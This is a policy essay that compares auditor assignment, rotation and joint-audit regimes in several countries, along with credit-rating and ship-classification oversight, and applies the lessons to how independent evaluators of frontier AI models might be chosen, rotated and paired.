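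In February 2023 the Korean Accounting Association proposed extending the period of free choice from six years to nine. It argued in Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* that audit quality was no different after nine years than after six. The association also reported that discretionary accruals had dropped sharply since the reform. Companies replied, in Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, that designated auditors might be refusing any unusual accounting choice, even a legitimate one. That is a fair objection to using accruals to measure audit quality, since an auditor who forbids all discretion will score well.

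The government also considered cutting the designated period to two years, but Asia Economy's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* reported that the original periods would stay. Later changes and proposals left the choice of auditor with the regulator but gave more weight to expertise and quality. Since 2024, companies in four construction and finance industries have been able to ask for an audit firm with specialists in their field, and in 2025 the option was extended to 11 industries. In July 2026 the Financial Services Commission, which oversees the system, proposed letting medium-sized audit firms with high audit quality take on large listed companies, according to Asia Economy. The largest accounting firms would also have to set up oversight bodies of outside members.

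### The American plan for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many securities built from mortgages, and later downgraded many of them severely. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) quoted an S&P official who wanted to discuss changing the agency's criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

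In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, to assign agencies to structured finance products, the class of securities that had caused the trouble. The text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The system would have worked as follows:

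1. An issuer that wanted a first rating had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board and could not approach an agency itself.
2. The board picked an agency that it had approved for that type of security. It could use a lottery, a rota or another published method, but could not consider which agency the issuer preferred.
3. The agency could refuse if it explained why in writing, and the board would then pick another.
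4. The issuer paid the agency a reasonable fee.
5. Every year the board compared each agency's ratings with how the securities had performed and with other agencies' ratings. Its selection method could give more work to agencies with a better record.

Investors' representatives would hold a majority on the board, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. Investors lose money when ratings are too generous, so they have good reason to want accurate ones. But the SEC noted that some investors may buy only securities above a certain grade, which could give them an interest in higher ratings.

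Congress weakened the plan before it became law. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of July 2010, required the SEC to study assignment and then establish a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". This wording let the SEC decide that no rule was necessary. If it acted, it had to adopt the Senate's version unless it found a better alternative.

The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012. They set out the advantages and drawbacks of several systems without choosing one, and proposed a public discussion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the staff's main doubt about assignment was that issuers could still shop around by buying extra ratings to set beside the assigned one, which the amendment expressly allowed. The staff also warned that some agencies might not apply to take part.

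At the public discussion in May 2013, S&P's representative said that government assignment could create uncertainty and slow markets. An executive from a smaller agency supported a rota, which might have helped that agency take work from the three dominant firms. The SEC then chose not to write a rule. In *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, Dyess (2015) blames an outcry from the rating industry for the removal of the original amendment from the bill. Dyess expects the board to be hard to run and to create new conflicts of interest, but judges it the best available way to break the link between issuers and agencies.

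The SEC never tried the system, so its failure was political and is little evidence of whether assigned ratings would have been more accurate. The failure does show the risk of leaving the decision to a regulator that may do nothing. Section 939F is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, and issuers still choose their rating agencies.

### A clearinghouse for AI evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI. It recommends that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee the firms that audit AI systems, accredit them against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to pay for audits, and decide which firm audits which developer.

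The fees would be opt-in, which is a serious weakness if developers can stay out. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to join, or leave after receiving one. Large customers or insurers might make membership hard to avoid by insisting on it. Otherwise, the clearinghouse would test the developers that least needed testing. Much of the Korean system's strength comes from the fact that companies cannot opt out.

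The doubt about extra credit ratings also applies to AI evaluations, because a developer with a poor report from an assigned evaluator could hire a friendlier one and publicise the second report. Disclosure rules like those in the Senate's amendment would be better than banning further tests, which can find dangers that the first evaluator missed. The amendment required issuers to state publicly whether a rating came from an assigned agency, and made it illegal to pass off a later rating as the assigned one. An AI clearinghouse could copy both rules and publish the assigned report itself.

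The amendment's plan to reward accuracy would be harder to copy for AI evaluation. A board can compare rating agencies over thousands of ratings because each security eventually defaults or pays out. But when an evaluator says that a model cannot help build a weapon, there may never be an event that shows whether the evaluator was right.

### Expertise and political influence

The main drawback of assigning evaluators is that the assigned evaluator may know less than the one the developer would have chosen, which can easily cancel out the gain in independence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability in a model and a generalist has a 50% chance. The developer would hire the specialist, who might be tempted to play down a bad result, while a clearinghouse might send the generalist, who would report it honestly. The generalist is the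 better choice only if the specialist would report fewer than five in eight of the dangers they found, since 80% × 5/8 = 50%.

The clearinghouse can avoid most of this loss by assigning specialists, as Korea now does for some industries. It would choose at random only among evaluators accredited in the field the test covers. The developer could object to an evaluator on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but could not name a replacement.

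Political influence is harder to deal with. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission, have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. Partly for this reason, the group wants private firms to do the audits, but a federal clearinghouse would still accredit the firms and assign them to developers. An administration could use that power to protect a favoured developer or to send a hostile evaluator to one it disliked.

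Developers have reason to worry about a government choosing their evaluators. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes how the US federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch. The government cited national security, but Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. Whoever was right, a developer in such a dispute would not trust an evaluator picked by the same government. The Federation of American Scientists has also criticised an existing federal scheme for selecting "trusted partners" in AI testing because it has no established criteria.

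Handing the job to the industry would create the opposite problem. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A discussion on Lawfare raised the concern that other countries might not trust an American body funded by the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently managed fund to pay qualified assessors. This would limit developers' control over the money, but someone would still have to choose the assessor.

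A lottery offers some protection, because officials cannot be pressed to pick a particular evaluator if they don't make the choice. The pressure would then move to accreditation, where removing one strict firm from a short list could affect every later draw. The clearinghouse would therefore need to publish its criteria, give written reasons for each rejection and allow appeals to a court. Its board could follow the Senate's model and give most seats to those who would suffer from a lenient test, such as insurers and large customers. Fixed terms would prevent a new administration from replacing them all at once. If *Slaughter* makes such protection impossible for a federal body, Congress could have a non-profit run the draw and limit the government to checking that it followed the rules.

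## Compulsory change of auditor in Italy and the European Union

South Korea's system makes a company change auditors and also takes away its choice of the new one. Since 1975, Italian law has required listed companies to replace their audit firm after nine years, but each company picks the replacement itself. Italy is therefore the best place to see what mandatory rotation achieves on its own. The European Union adopted a looser version in 2014, while the United States considered the idea and dropped it.

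### Arguments for and against rotation

Rotation mainly addresses the familiarity threat. After decades with one company, an auditor may repeat last year's tests without much thought. TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024) cites a count of 18 companies that had kept the same auditor for at least 100 years. A study of 3,465 misstatements by American companies, described by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), linked longer audit relationships to slower discovery of the errors.

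Rotation also means that a rival will eventually examine the auditor's work, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. Researchers call this the embarrassment effect. A client's threat to dismiss its auditor is also weaker if the auditor must leave soon anyway.

The main argument against rotation is that it discards the old auditor's knowledge. The new auditor has to learn how the business works, largely from the managers whose figures it should question. Opponents also argue that a departing auditor may make less effort in its final year, because good work can no longer get it reappointed, whereas supporters expect it to take extra care.

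*What Do We Know About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?* (Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott, 2012) is a review of the evidence written for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland. In most experiments, auditors behaved more independently when they had to rotate. Most studies of real audits found that quality was better, or at least no worse, when the auditor had worked for the client longer.

Most of those real audits came from countries where companies change auditor only when they want to. A company that manipulates its profits may fall out with its auditor early, so audits from short relationships could look worse even if longer relationships did nothing to improve audits. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) show in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* that this kind of bias affects the usual comparisons between long and short relationships. A compulsory rule reduces the problem because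 well-run and badly run companies both have to switch.

Some rules replace only the partner who leads the audit. American law requires that partner to step down after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. Replacing the partner breaks up a personal relationship with little disruption, since the firm keeps its files, its methods and most of the team. But the firm also keeps the fee, and the new partner may not want to expose a colleague's mistakes.

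### Fees, hours and quality in Italy

Italy applied its rule to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. Until 2006 a company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, and most companies kept the same firm for the full nine years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, studied auditors' fees and working hours around these changes. Departing auditors worked as hard as usual in their final year but charged 7% more than normal. Their successors charged 16% less than normal in the first year and worked 17% more hours, which works out to about 28% less per hour.

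The new auditors more than recovered this discount by charging above the normal rate in later years. This raises costs, and it is also bad for independence because an auditor who starts at a discount needs to keep the client long enough to earn the money back. The size of the extra cost is less certain. Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2012), in *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, found that the total paid to Italian auditors did not change after rotation, though a larger share of it was for audit work.

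Cameran, Francis and colleagues also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. The Italian evidence therefore supports the concern that knowledge is lost when auditors change, but not the concern that auditors make less effort before they leave. The researchers concluded that this evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

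Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found a similar pattern but explained it differently. They studied non-financial listed companies from 1985 to 2004 and, like many of the Korean researchers, judged quality mainly by unusual accruals. Auditors were stricter in their third and last term than in the first two. They reasoned that auditors in the third term no longer had a reappointment to lose.

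The right rule depends on why auditors improve. If they improve because they learn, rotation replaces them when they are at their best. But if the reason is that they no longer need the client's approval, the renewals are the problem, and a single long term would remove it. Figures from Consob, Italy's market regulator, suggest that learning is at least part of the explanation. Of the audit partners it suspended between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in their first three years with the client, and the rate fell again in each later term. Auditors in their second term still wanted a renewal, so the hope of reappointment cannot explain why they did better than auditors in their first.

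In 2006 Italy abolished renewals, so a company now appoints its auditor once, for nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's data stop too early to show whether auditors became stricter from the start of the appointment.

### A new firm or a new partner

Since 2006 Italy has also required audit firms to change the lead partner, at first after six years and later after seven. A new firm always brings a new partner, so comparing audits before and after a change of firm cannot by itself show which change mattered. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) separated the two effects using Italian data from 2006 to 2012. A change of partner was associated with a fall of 26% to 36% in several signs of manipulated earnings, and a change of firm added no further improvement.

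Horton and colleagues offer an explanation for this that would weaken the case for rotating partners but not firms. Italian partners know that a rival firm will take over eventually, so they may correct a predecessor's errors before the rival finds them. Without that prospect, a new partner might keep quiet to protect the firm's reputation and avoid a quarrel with the client.

Evidence from the United States, where only partners have to rotate, fits this second explanation. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied American companies from 2008 to 2014 and found little benefit from a new partner's fresh look and no sign that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed. Italy has never rotated partners without also rotating firms, so Horton and colleagues could not test which explanation is right.

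A new audit firm does seem to focus on different issues. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the "key audit matters" that European auditors report, which are the issues they judged most significant in the audit. These changed considerably when a new firm arrived and only slightly when a new partner did. The change does not necessarily mean the audit was better, but it is what one would expect if new auditors notice new things.

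Combining the two rules can create a new problem. If a firm may stay for nine years and a partner for seven, a partner who serves the full term leaves a successor only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality under partners with the shorter period. They had predicted this because such partners gain less from getting to know the client. Legislators could avoid the problem by making the firm's limit a multiple of the partner's.

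### Spain's abandoned rule

*Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2007) showed that no Spanish company ever had to change auditor under the country's rotation rule, though opponents of rotation often cited Spain as a country that had tried it and given up. A 1988 law set a fixed appointment of three to nine years, during which the company could dismiss the auditor only for "fair cause". After that, the company could not reappoint the auditor for three years.

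Many companies signed for the minimum of three years. As those contracts neared their end, auditors pressed for extensions. In 1991 the regulator let companies reappoint the same firm as long as the total did not exceed nine years. That put off the first compulsory changes until 1997, but parliament repealed the rule in 1995.

Carrera and colleagues attribute the repeal largely to politics. The governing Socialists had lost their majority and relied on CiU, a Catalan party that had always opposed rotation. According to the Spanish financial press, the Socialists accepted CiU's amendment in return for support on another bill. Legislators did not discuss how audits had fared under the rule. Yet in 2002 the head of the American accountants' institute told a congressional hearing that Spain had dropped rotation because it did not achieve its goals. Critics also relied on a Spanish study that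 was a mathematical model with no data from Spanish audits. Spain's repeal is therefore not evidence for or against rotation.

### The European rule and its results

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits how long an audit firm may serve a listed company, bank or insurer. Its main terms are:

- An audit firm may stay for at most ten years, and member states may set a shorter limit.
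- Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first period, or 24 if it then appoints a second auditor and the two report jointly.
- In exceptional cases the national authority may grant up to two more years.
- A firm that has reached the limit must wait four years before it can return, as must the other members of its network in the EU.
- Lead partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three. The firm must also rotate its other senior staff gradually, one person at a time.
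- The departing firm must give its successor access to its earlier detailed reports to the company's audit committee.

The European Commission first proposed a six-year limit. With the extensions, a company may be able to keep one audit firm for two decades, which is a mild rule if the worry is that auditors grow too familiar with their clients. It is also early to judge the results, because the regulation took effect in June 2016 and an audit firm that started then reached its tenth year only in 2026.

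One aim of the EU rule was to help smaller audit firms compete with the four largest. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the companies covered by the rule with unlisted companies, with the United States and with Italy, where rotation was already compulsory. It found that the rule reduced concentration little or not at all. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, likewise describes a market that the biggest firms still dominate, with far fewer auditors than before. In Spain, according to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, many more companies changed auditors after the reform. Newly appointed auditors offered large discounts, as they had before the reform, and companies bought less non-audit work from their auditors.

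The evidence also conflicts on whether rotation makes auditors look more independent. Horton and colleagues found that Italian investors trusted earnings less after a change of audit firm and more after a change of audit partner. *Investors' Perceptions on Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, a thesis on companies listed in Lisbon, found that investors valued a new firm but did not react significantly to a new partner.

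Florio, in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, examined 128 studies and found it hard to say whether rotation improves audits, because the answer varies with the kind of rotation, the method and the country's other rules. Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, however, read the latest research on compulsory changes as showing that rotating firms has limited or negative effects on quality, and that rotating partners may be the more balanced solution. Both of them worked on the Italian studies, so their view is not fully independent of that research, but the evidence does tend to support it.

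### Why the United States dropped the idea

In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) asked for public comment on rotating the audit firms of American listed companies. Its chairman explained the reasoning in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (Doty, 2011). Clients pay their auditors, and Doty saw rotation as a way to counter this conflict of interest. The board also asked whether a rotation rule should apply only to audit relationships of more than ten years.

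Hanson (2011), in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, urged fellow board members to proceed cautiously. An earlier government study had found no clear evidence that rotation would help, and partners already had to rotate. Legislators opposed the plan in July 2013, and according to Horton and colleagues the board dropped it in early 2014 under political pressure. The decision was defensible on the evidence, but rotation would only partly have addressed Doty's concern. It shortens how long a client pays one auditor, but the next auditor also depends on that client for its fee.

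### How long an AI evaluator should stay

A ten-year limit, which the EU also applies to the auditors of large online platforms, would hardly affect frontier AI. If a developer released a major model every four months, an evaluator could test 30 models before it had to be replaced. A one-year limit would allow three, and the evaluator might spend the first learning how the developer works.

The amount of knowledge lost by changing evaluators depends on their job. A team that measures a model's hacking skills through the public interface can use the same tasks with any developer, so replacing it wastes little knowledge. A team that reviews the developer's internal evidence has to learn how the company trains and monitors its models, and whom to ask when a document seems incomplete. Much of this knowledge stays useful when a new model comes out. These reviewers therefore need longer terms,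 although they are also the most likely to grow too close to the developer's staff.

Theory offers some support for rotating AI evaluators. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a model in which compulsory rotation is worthwhile only in markets where each auditor depends heavily on a few clients. An evaluator with two or three large customers is in that position. But forced changes may harm a market with few evaluators. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, modelled competition among a small number of audit firms and found that longer relationships reduced costs and misstatements, and that forced switching disrupted these benefits. Frontier AI has few developers and few evaluators, so neither model settles whether rotation should be compulsory, and the shortage of evaluators also limits how often developers could rotate.

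### A new lead evaluator, an overlap or a fixed term

The cheapest option is to keep the evaluator and replace the person who leads the work. This addresses the familiarity threat, at least between individuals, but not self-interest or intimidation, because the organisation still wants the next contract. In a small non-profit, the new lead may also be a close colleague of the old one, and few others may have the skills. If several senior people have to change, they should not all leave at once. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that audit quality was consistently higher when two signing partners left at different times than when they left together.

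Overlapping terms would limit the knowledge lost when evaluators change. The next evaluator would join before the present one leaves, help to test one model and learn how the developer's systems work. American audit firms similarly have a successor shadow the audit when a partner is about to step down. An overlap between organisations would also weaken the self-review threat, since an evaluator may be reluctant to admit that it missed a danger in an earlier model, and its successor would not have that reason to keep quiet. The successor should run some tests of its own before it reads its predecessor's conclusions, or it may simply adopt them. If each contract lasted three years and overlapped with the next by six months, a new one would start every two and a half years, and the developer would pay on average about 20% more than for one evaluator at a time.

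A fixed, non-renewable contract that the developer cannot end early addresses intimidation and much of self-interest, because the developer cannot threaten to dismiss the evaluator or offer renewal as a reward. Both protections are necessary. In Belgium, as Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues describe, a company could not dismiss its auditor during a three-year term but could decline to renew the contract, so the auditor still had a reason to please the client as the term ran out. Spain's original law and Italy's single nine-year term come closer to providing both protections.

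A developer that cannot dismiss an evaluator can still delay its access or offer it an unfinished model, so the contract should fix the fee, the access and the notice before each release for the whole term. It also has to allow the dismissal of an evaluator that is incompetent or leaks secrets. Spain's law never defined "fair cause" for dismissal, so an AI contract should list the grounds and let a regulator or arbitrator decide whether they apply. The evaluator should also accept no other paid work from the developer during the term or for some years afterwards, since the developer could otherwise offer later work as a reward in place of renewal. The evaluator and the developer would still grow familiar with each other, but over three years rather than nine.

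For evaluators with deep access, a three-year fixed term with an overlap looks better than a rule that only replaces the lead. It sacrifices some of the knowledge that made Italian auditors better later in their terms, but it removes the developer's easiest way to punish a bad report. For tests through the public interface, shorter contracts would be enough.

None of this prevents opinion shopping when a term ends. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues warn that compulsory rotation can make it harder for outsiders to tell a routine change of auditor from a suspicious one. A developer that wanted a more lenient evaluator could wait for the contract to expire, and the switch would look routine. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the successor.

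## Two auditors at once in France and Denmark

Since 1966, French law has required listed companies to have two audit firms work on the same accounts at the same time, rather than one after the other as in rotation. Denmark had a similar rule for decades and dropped it in 2005, which let researchers compare audits by two firms with audits by one. They mostly found that audits by two firms cost more and were no better, but at many Danish companies the second auditor did very little.

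### How a joint audit works

According to H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a guide from the French audit regulator, the two firms proceed as follows:

1. Each firm studies the company, assesses where its accounts might be wrong and decides how large an error would matter.
2. The firms agree on a plan and divide the detailed checks between them.
3. Each firm reviews the other's procedures, evidence and conclusions.
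4. The firms analyse the main issues together and discuss them with the company's management.
5. They sign one opinion. If they disagree, the report sets out both views.

Both firms are responsible for the opinion. If they share a fault, an investor who lost money because of it can claim full compensation from either firm, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. Each firm therefore has a reason to read the other's work carefully.

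The firms must also divide the work fairly evenly. H3C presumes that a split is balanced if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70%. The firms must also be independent of each other. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1993 report which found that both auditors belonged to the same network at about a fifth of the 100 largest French companies. The profession then banned the practice.

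In a double audit, two firms each do all the work, which produces two measurements of everything at about twice the price. For most items in a joint audit, only one firm checks directly and the other reads its file, though both usually examine the largest and most doubtful items. The extra cost is therefore smaller, and H3C cites estimates of 10% to 30%.

A company with two auditors has to persuade both of them to keep quiet about an irregularity. The best-known French success was at the media group Vivendi Universal in the early 2000s. One auditor, Arthur Andersen, kept silent about how the group had accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The other, a smaller French firm called Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the market regulator.

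### Denmark's "lunch auditors"

Danish law required two auditors but did not specify how they should share the work, and by the 1990s the split was often lopsided. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, published by the French regulator under its later name, H2A, describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. Lunch auditors were apparently rare, but a 2002 survey of Danish companies found that one firm did at least 80% of the audit at about half of them.

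Denmark's parliament voted in 2001 to make the second auditor optional, partly because of the cost. In 2005, the first year they had the choice, 68% of listed companies appointed a single auditor, and by 2019, 98% did. Few companies thought a second auditor was worth paying for, although the investors and lenders who benefit most from a strict audit don't make the choice.

### What the second firm cost and achieved

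Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen studied Danish listed companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), reports their main results. Companies with two auditors paid about 10% to 25% more in audit fees than those with one, but their abnormal accruals were no different. Abnormal accruals are a rough sign of manipulated profits, which researchers also used in South Korea and Italy. The result on fees is less certain than the result on quality, because the fee gap faded after three years and an earlier version of the study, with a sample of 582, found no effect on fees.

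*Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) also found that the savings from dropping an auditor were brief. Only companies where one of the two audit firms had been dominant received a discount. An earlier version, based on 117 companies, linked the discount mainly to companies where both auditors had done a significant share of the work, so this finding probably depends on how the small sample is analysed. In later work, Holm and Thinggaard also found no difference in accruals between joint audits and audits by one of the four largest firms, and most of the finance directors they surveyed saw no difference in quality.

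The Danish results are good evidence against a rule that requires two signatures and leaves the rest to the company. They are weaker evidence against the French system, because many of the Danish joint audits were close to single audits. A study of Danish joint audits from 2009 to 2012 found lower quality where the firms shared the work more evenly, perhaps because coordination was harder. Balance alone might therefore not have been enough to make the Danish rule work.

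France is harder to study because every company of the relevant kind has two auditors. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, compared auditor pairs at 467 listed companies in 2003. Companies with one of the four largest audit firms in the pair had smaller profit-raising accruals than companies with none, and the difference was larger for companies with two. But these companies also had less family control and more dispersed owners, so they may have wanted stricter audits. Because the study only compares pairs, it cannot show whether two auditors are better than one.

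One study of French, Italian and British companies found that audit fees were about 40% higher in France and accruals were similar. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) disagree about quality. They found that the higher French fees went with lower audit risk, and they also used auditors' readiness to warn that a company might fail as a sign of better audits. Comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of the second auditor, because France also appoints auditors for six years and has restricted the other services they may sell to a client.

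Most studies that Dijkgraaf and colleagues reviewed found no effect on quality from using two auditors. The main exception is that Swedish companies that voluntarily used two auditors had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings. But companies that volunteer for extra scrutiny may well have been more careful to begin with.

### Relying on the other firm's effort

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show how a second auditor could make an audit worse. Each firm decides how much effort to put into gathering precise evidence. It bears the cost of that effort, but the other firm shares the benefit, because better evidence makes either less likely to have to pay for a missed error.

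Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra week of testing costs a firm 60 and reduces the expected damages from a missed error by 100. A sole auditor would do the work. A joint auditor that would pay only half the damages would save 50, so it would skip the extra week and hope the other firm does the testing.

The two firms in this illustration are identical, but in the model the precision of the evidence depends on which firms are paired. Two large firms together gather evidence only as precise as one large firm would alone. A large firm paired with a small, less efficient one may gather less precise evidence than the large firm would alone.

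The model also predicts that two large firms will charge less than one, but most studies have found higher fees. An experiment by Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander gives some support to the main concern the model raises. They asked experienced Dutch auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Those who believed they were part of a joint audit were the least sceptical, and those who expected a review inside their own firm were the most sceptical. All the groups took about the same time and considered about as many facts, so the joint auditors don't seem to have worked less, but they may have felt less responsible for the answer.

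A client may also play its two auditors off against each other. A partner at PwC France told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that a company might be tempted to "opinion shop" between them. The largest firms, including PwC, have a commercial reason to dislike joint audits, which give work to their smaller rivals, but the risk is real wherever a client can easily replace the stricter auditor. France's six-year appointments reduce this risk.

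### Building up smaller firms

In Britain the case for joint audits was mainly about competition. When the Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) appeared, four firms audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. The authority wanted most of these companies to appoint two auditors, at least one from outside the four. The smaller firm would gain experience working alongside a larger one and meet the directors who choose auditors. Many of these directors doubted that smaller firms could do the job.

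To prevent lunch auditors, each firm would normally receive at least 30% of the fee. The most complex companies would be exempt at first, as would any company that hired a smaller firm as its only auditor. The authority expected the smaller firms to earn at least 10% to 12% of the fees after ten years. It rejected shared audits, in which the smaller firm checks a subsidiary and only the larger one signs for the whole group, because these would confirm the view that smaller firms were second-rate.

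In 2021 the government chose shared audits anyway. It reasoned that smaller firms would grow more easily if they were liable only for their own part of the audit. Experience in France gives the authority's argument some support. Joint audits probably helped one national firm, Mazars, survive as a fifth large competitor, but the five firms' combined share of French audit fees rose from 84% in 2002 to 96% in 2017.

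Few organisations can test frontier AI models either, so pairing a new evaluator with an established one could be a good way to train the newcomer. Deng and colleagues' model suggests that this is also the riskiest kind of pair. The newcomer should do a substantial part of the work and put its name to specific results, so that readers can tell what it did.

### Two evaluators of one AI model

Suppose that each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. More generally,

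chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each evaluator's chance of missing the capability and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's error makes the other's no more likely, and at 1 they always fail together.

| Correlation | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator prevents half as many misses as it would if the errors were independent, and at a correlation of 1 it prevents none.

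This gets worse if each evaluator relies on the other and tries less hard. If that raises each one's chance of missing the capability from 30% to 40%, then at a correlation of 0.5 both miss it 28% of the time. The developer would have paid for two evaluators and received little more protection than one diligent evaluator would give.

The calculation also assumes that both evaluators test for the same capability, as in a double audit. If they divide the work as French auditors do, one tests and the other reviews the results. If the reviewer catches one in three of the tester's misses, the chance of a miss falls from 30% to 20%. For AI, it makes sense to divide the routine tests but have both evaluators test for the most dangerous capabilities, each recording its own results before seeing the other's.

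More evaluators also mean more false alarms. If each of two evaluators wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will do so 19% of the time. The evaluators and the developer should agree beforehand on what happens if the evaluators disagree. The French rule, which puts both opinions in the report, would work well because it would stop the developer from publicising only the more favourable one.

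### Why evaluators miss the same things

Two evaluators can be separate organisations and still make the same mistakes, for several reasons:

- Test sets: if both use the same public tasks, neither will find an ability that the tasks don't cover.
- Access: if the developer gives both of them a version that refuses dangerous requests, neither can measure what the model would do without its safeguards. If both have only a week, both may stop before they find the right approach.
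- Methods: evaluators who write similar instructions and give the model similar tools will tend to fail on the same problems.
- Client: if both want the developer's next contract, both have a reason to interpret doubtful results generously.

Changing whose name is on the report does not address any of these problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who confirm the developer's tests, for example by re-running them, from outsiders who apply their own methods. As with back-checks, only an evaluator that uses its own methods is likely to find what a poorly designed test missed.

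French audits may offer a parallel. One study found that companies audited by one large firm and one smaller firm handled write-downs of overvalued acquisitions better than those audited by two of the largest firms. Another researcher suggested that two large firms with similar methods may rely on each other too much. But Francis and colleagues found evidence in favour of two large firms, so it's not clear that variety matters more than skill.

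A regulator could estimate the correlation by planting 100 dangerous abilities in test models and giving the models to both evaluators. If each evaluator missed 30 abilities, including 20 that both missed, the correlation would be (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. The estimate could be less accurate for real abilities, which may be harder to find than planted ones in ways that nobody expected.

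### Several bodies, one model

The US and UK government institutes have tried something close to this. In November 2024 they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had tested before release. They ran separate tests covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, and compared the model with earlier ones.

The public could therefore read the results but could not easily compare the two institutes' scores. The institutes used different tasks, so a gap between scores might have come from the tasks rather than from something either institute had missed. This difficulty comes partly from using different methods, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessments hard to compare in general. Evaluators could keep their own methods and add a small set of common tasks, which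 would show whether both had got similar performance from the model. Both institutes also depended on Anthropic for early access, so any limits on that access could have affected both sets of results.

In 2025 two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the findings. A rival developer has expertise few outside evaluators can match, and it doesn't need the other company's fee. Its methods may also reveal problems the first developer never thought to look for.

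But a rival is not an independent evaluator. It may gain customers if the other company's model looks bad, or it may test leniently because the other company will test its model in turn. Both companies also benefit if the public and legislators think the industry can check itself. Such an exchange is best treated as additional evidence, and it should not count as one of the evaluations if a rule requires two.

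## Ship classification societies paid by shipowners

A merchant ship usually has one classification society at a time as its technical inspector, and the shipowner chooses, pays and can replace it. After two tankers broke up off France and Spain, regulators made it harder for owners to escape a strict society by switching to another. Regulators also judge each society by how the ships it has classed fare in later inspections. AI regulators could do the same for evaluators if they can find something comparable to inspect.

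### What a society does and who relies on it

A classification society writes technical rules for designing, building and maintaining ships. Its surveyors check ships against those rules for a fee, and the society issues a class certificate to each ship that passes. Many societies also inspect ships on behalf of governments. The country that registers a ship, called the flag state, must certify that it meets international safety and pollution treaties, and often delegates this work to the society the owner already pays.

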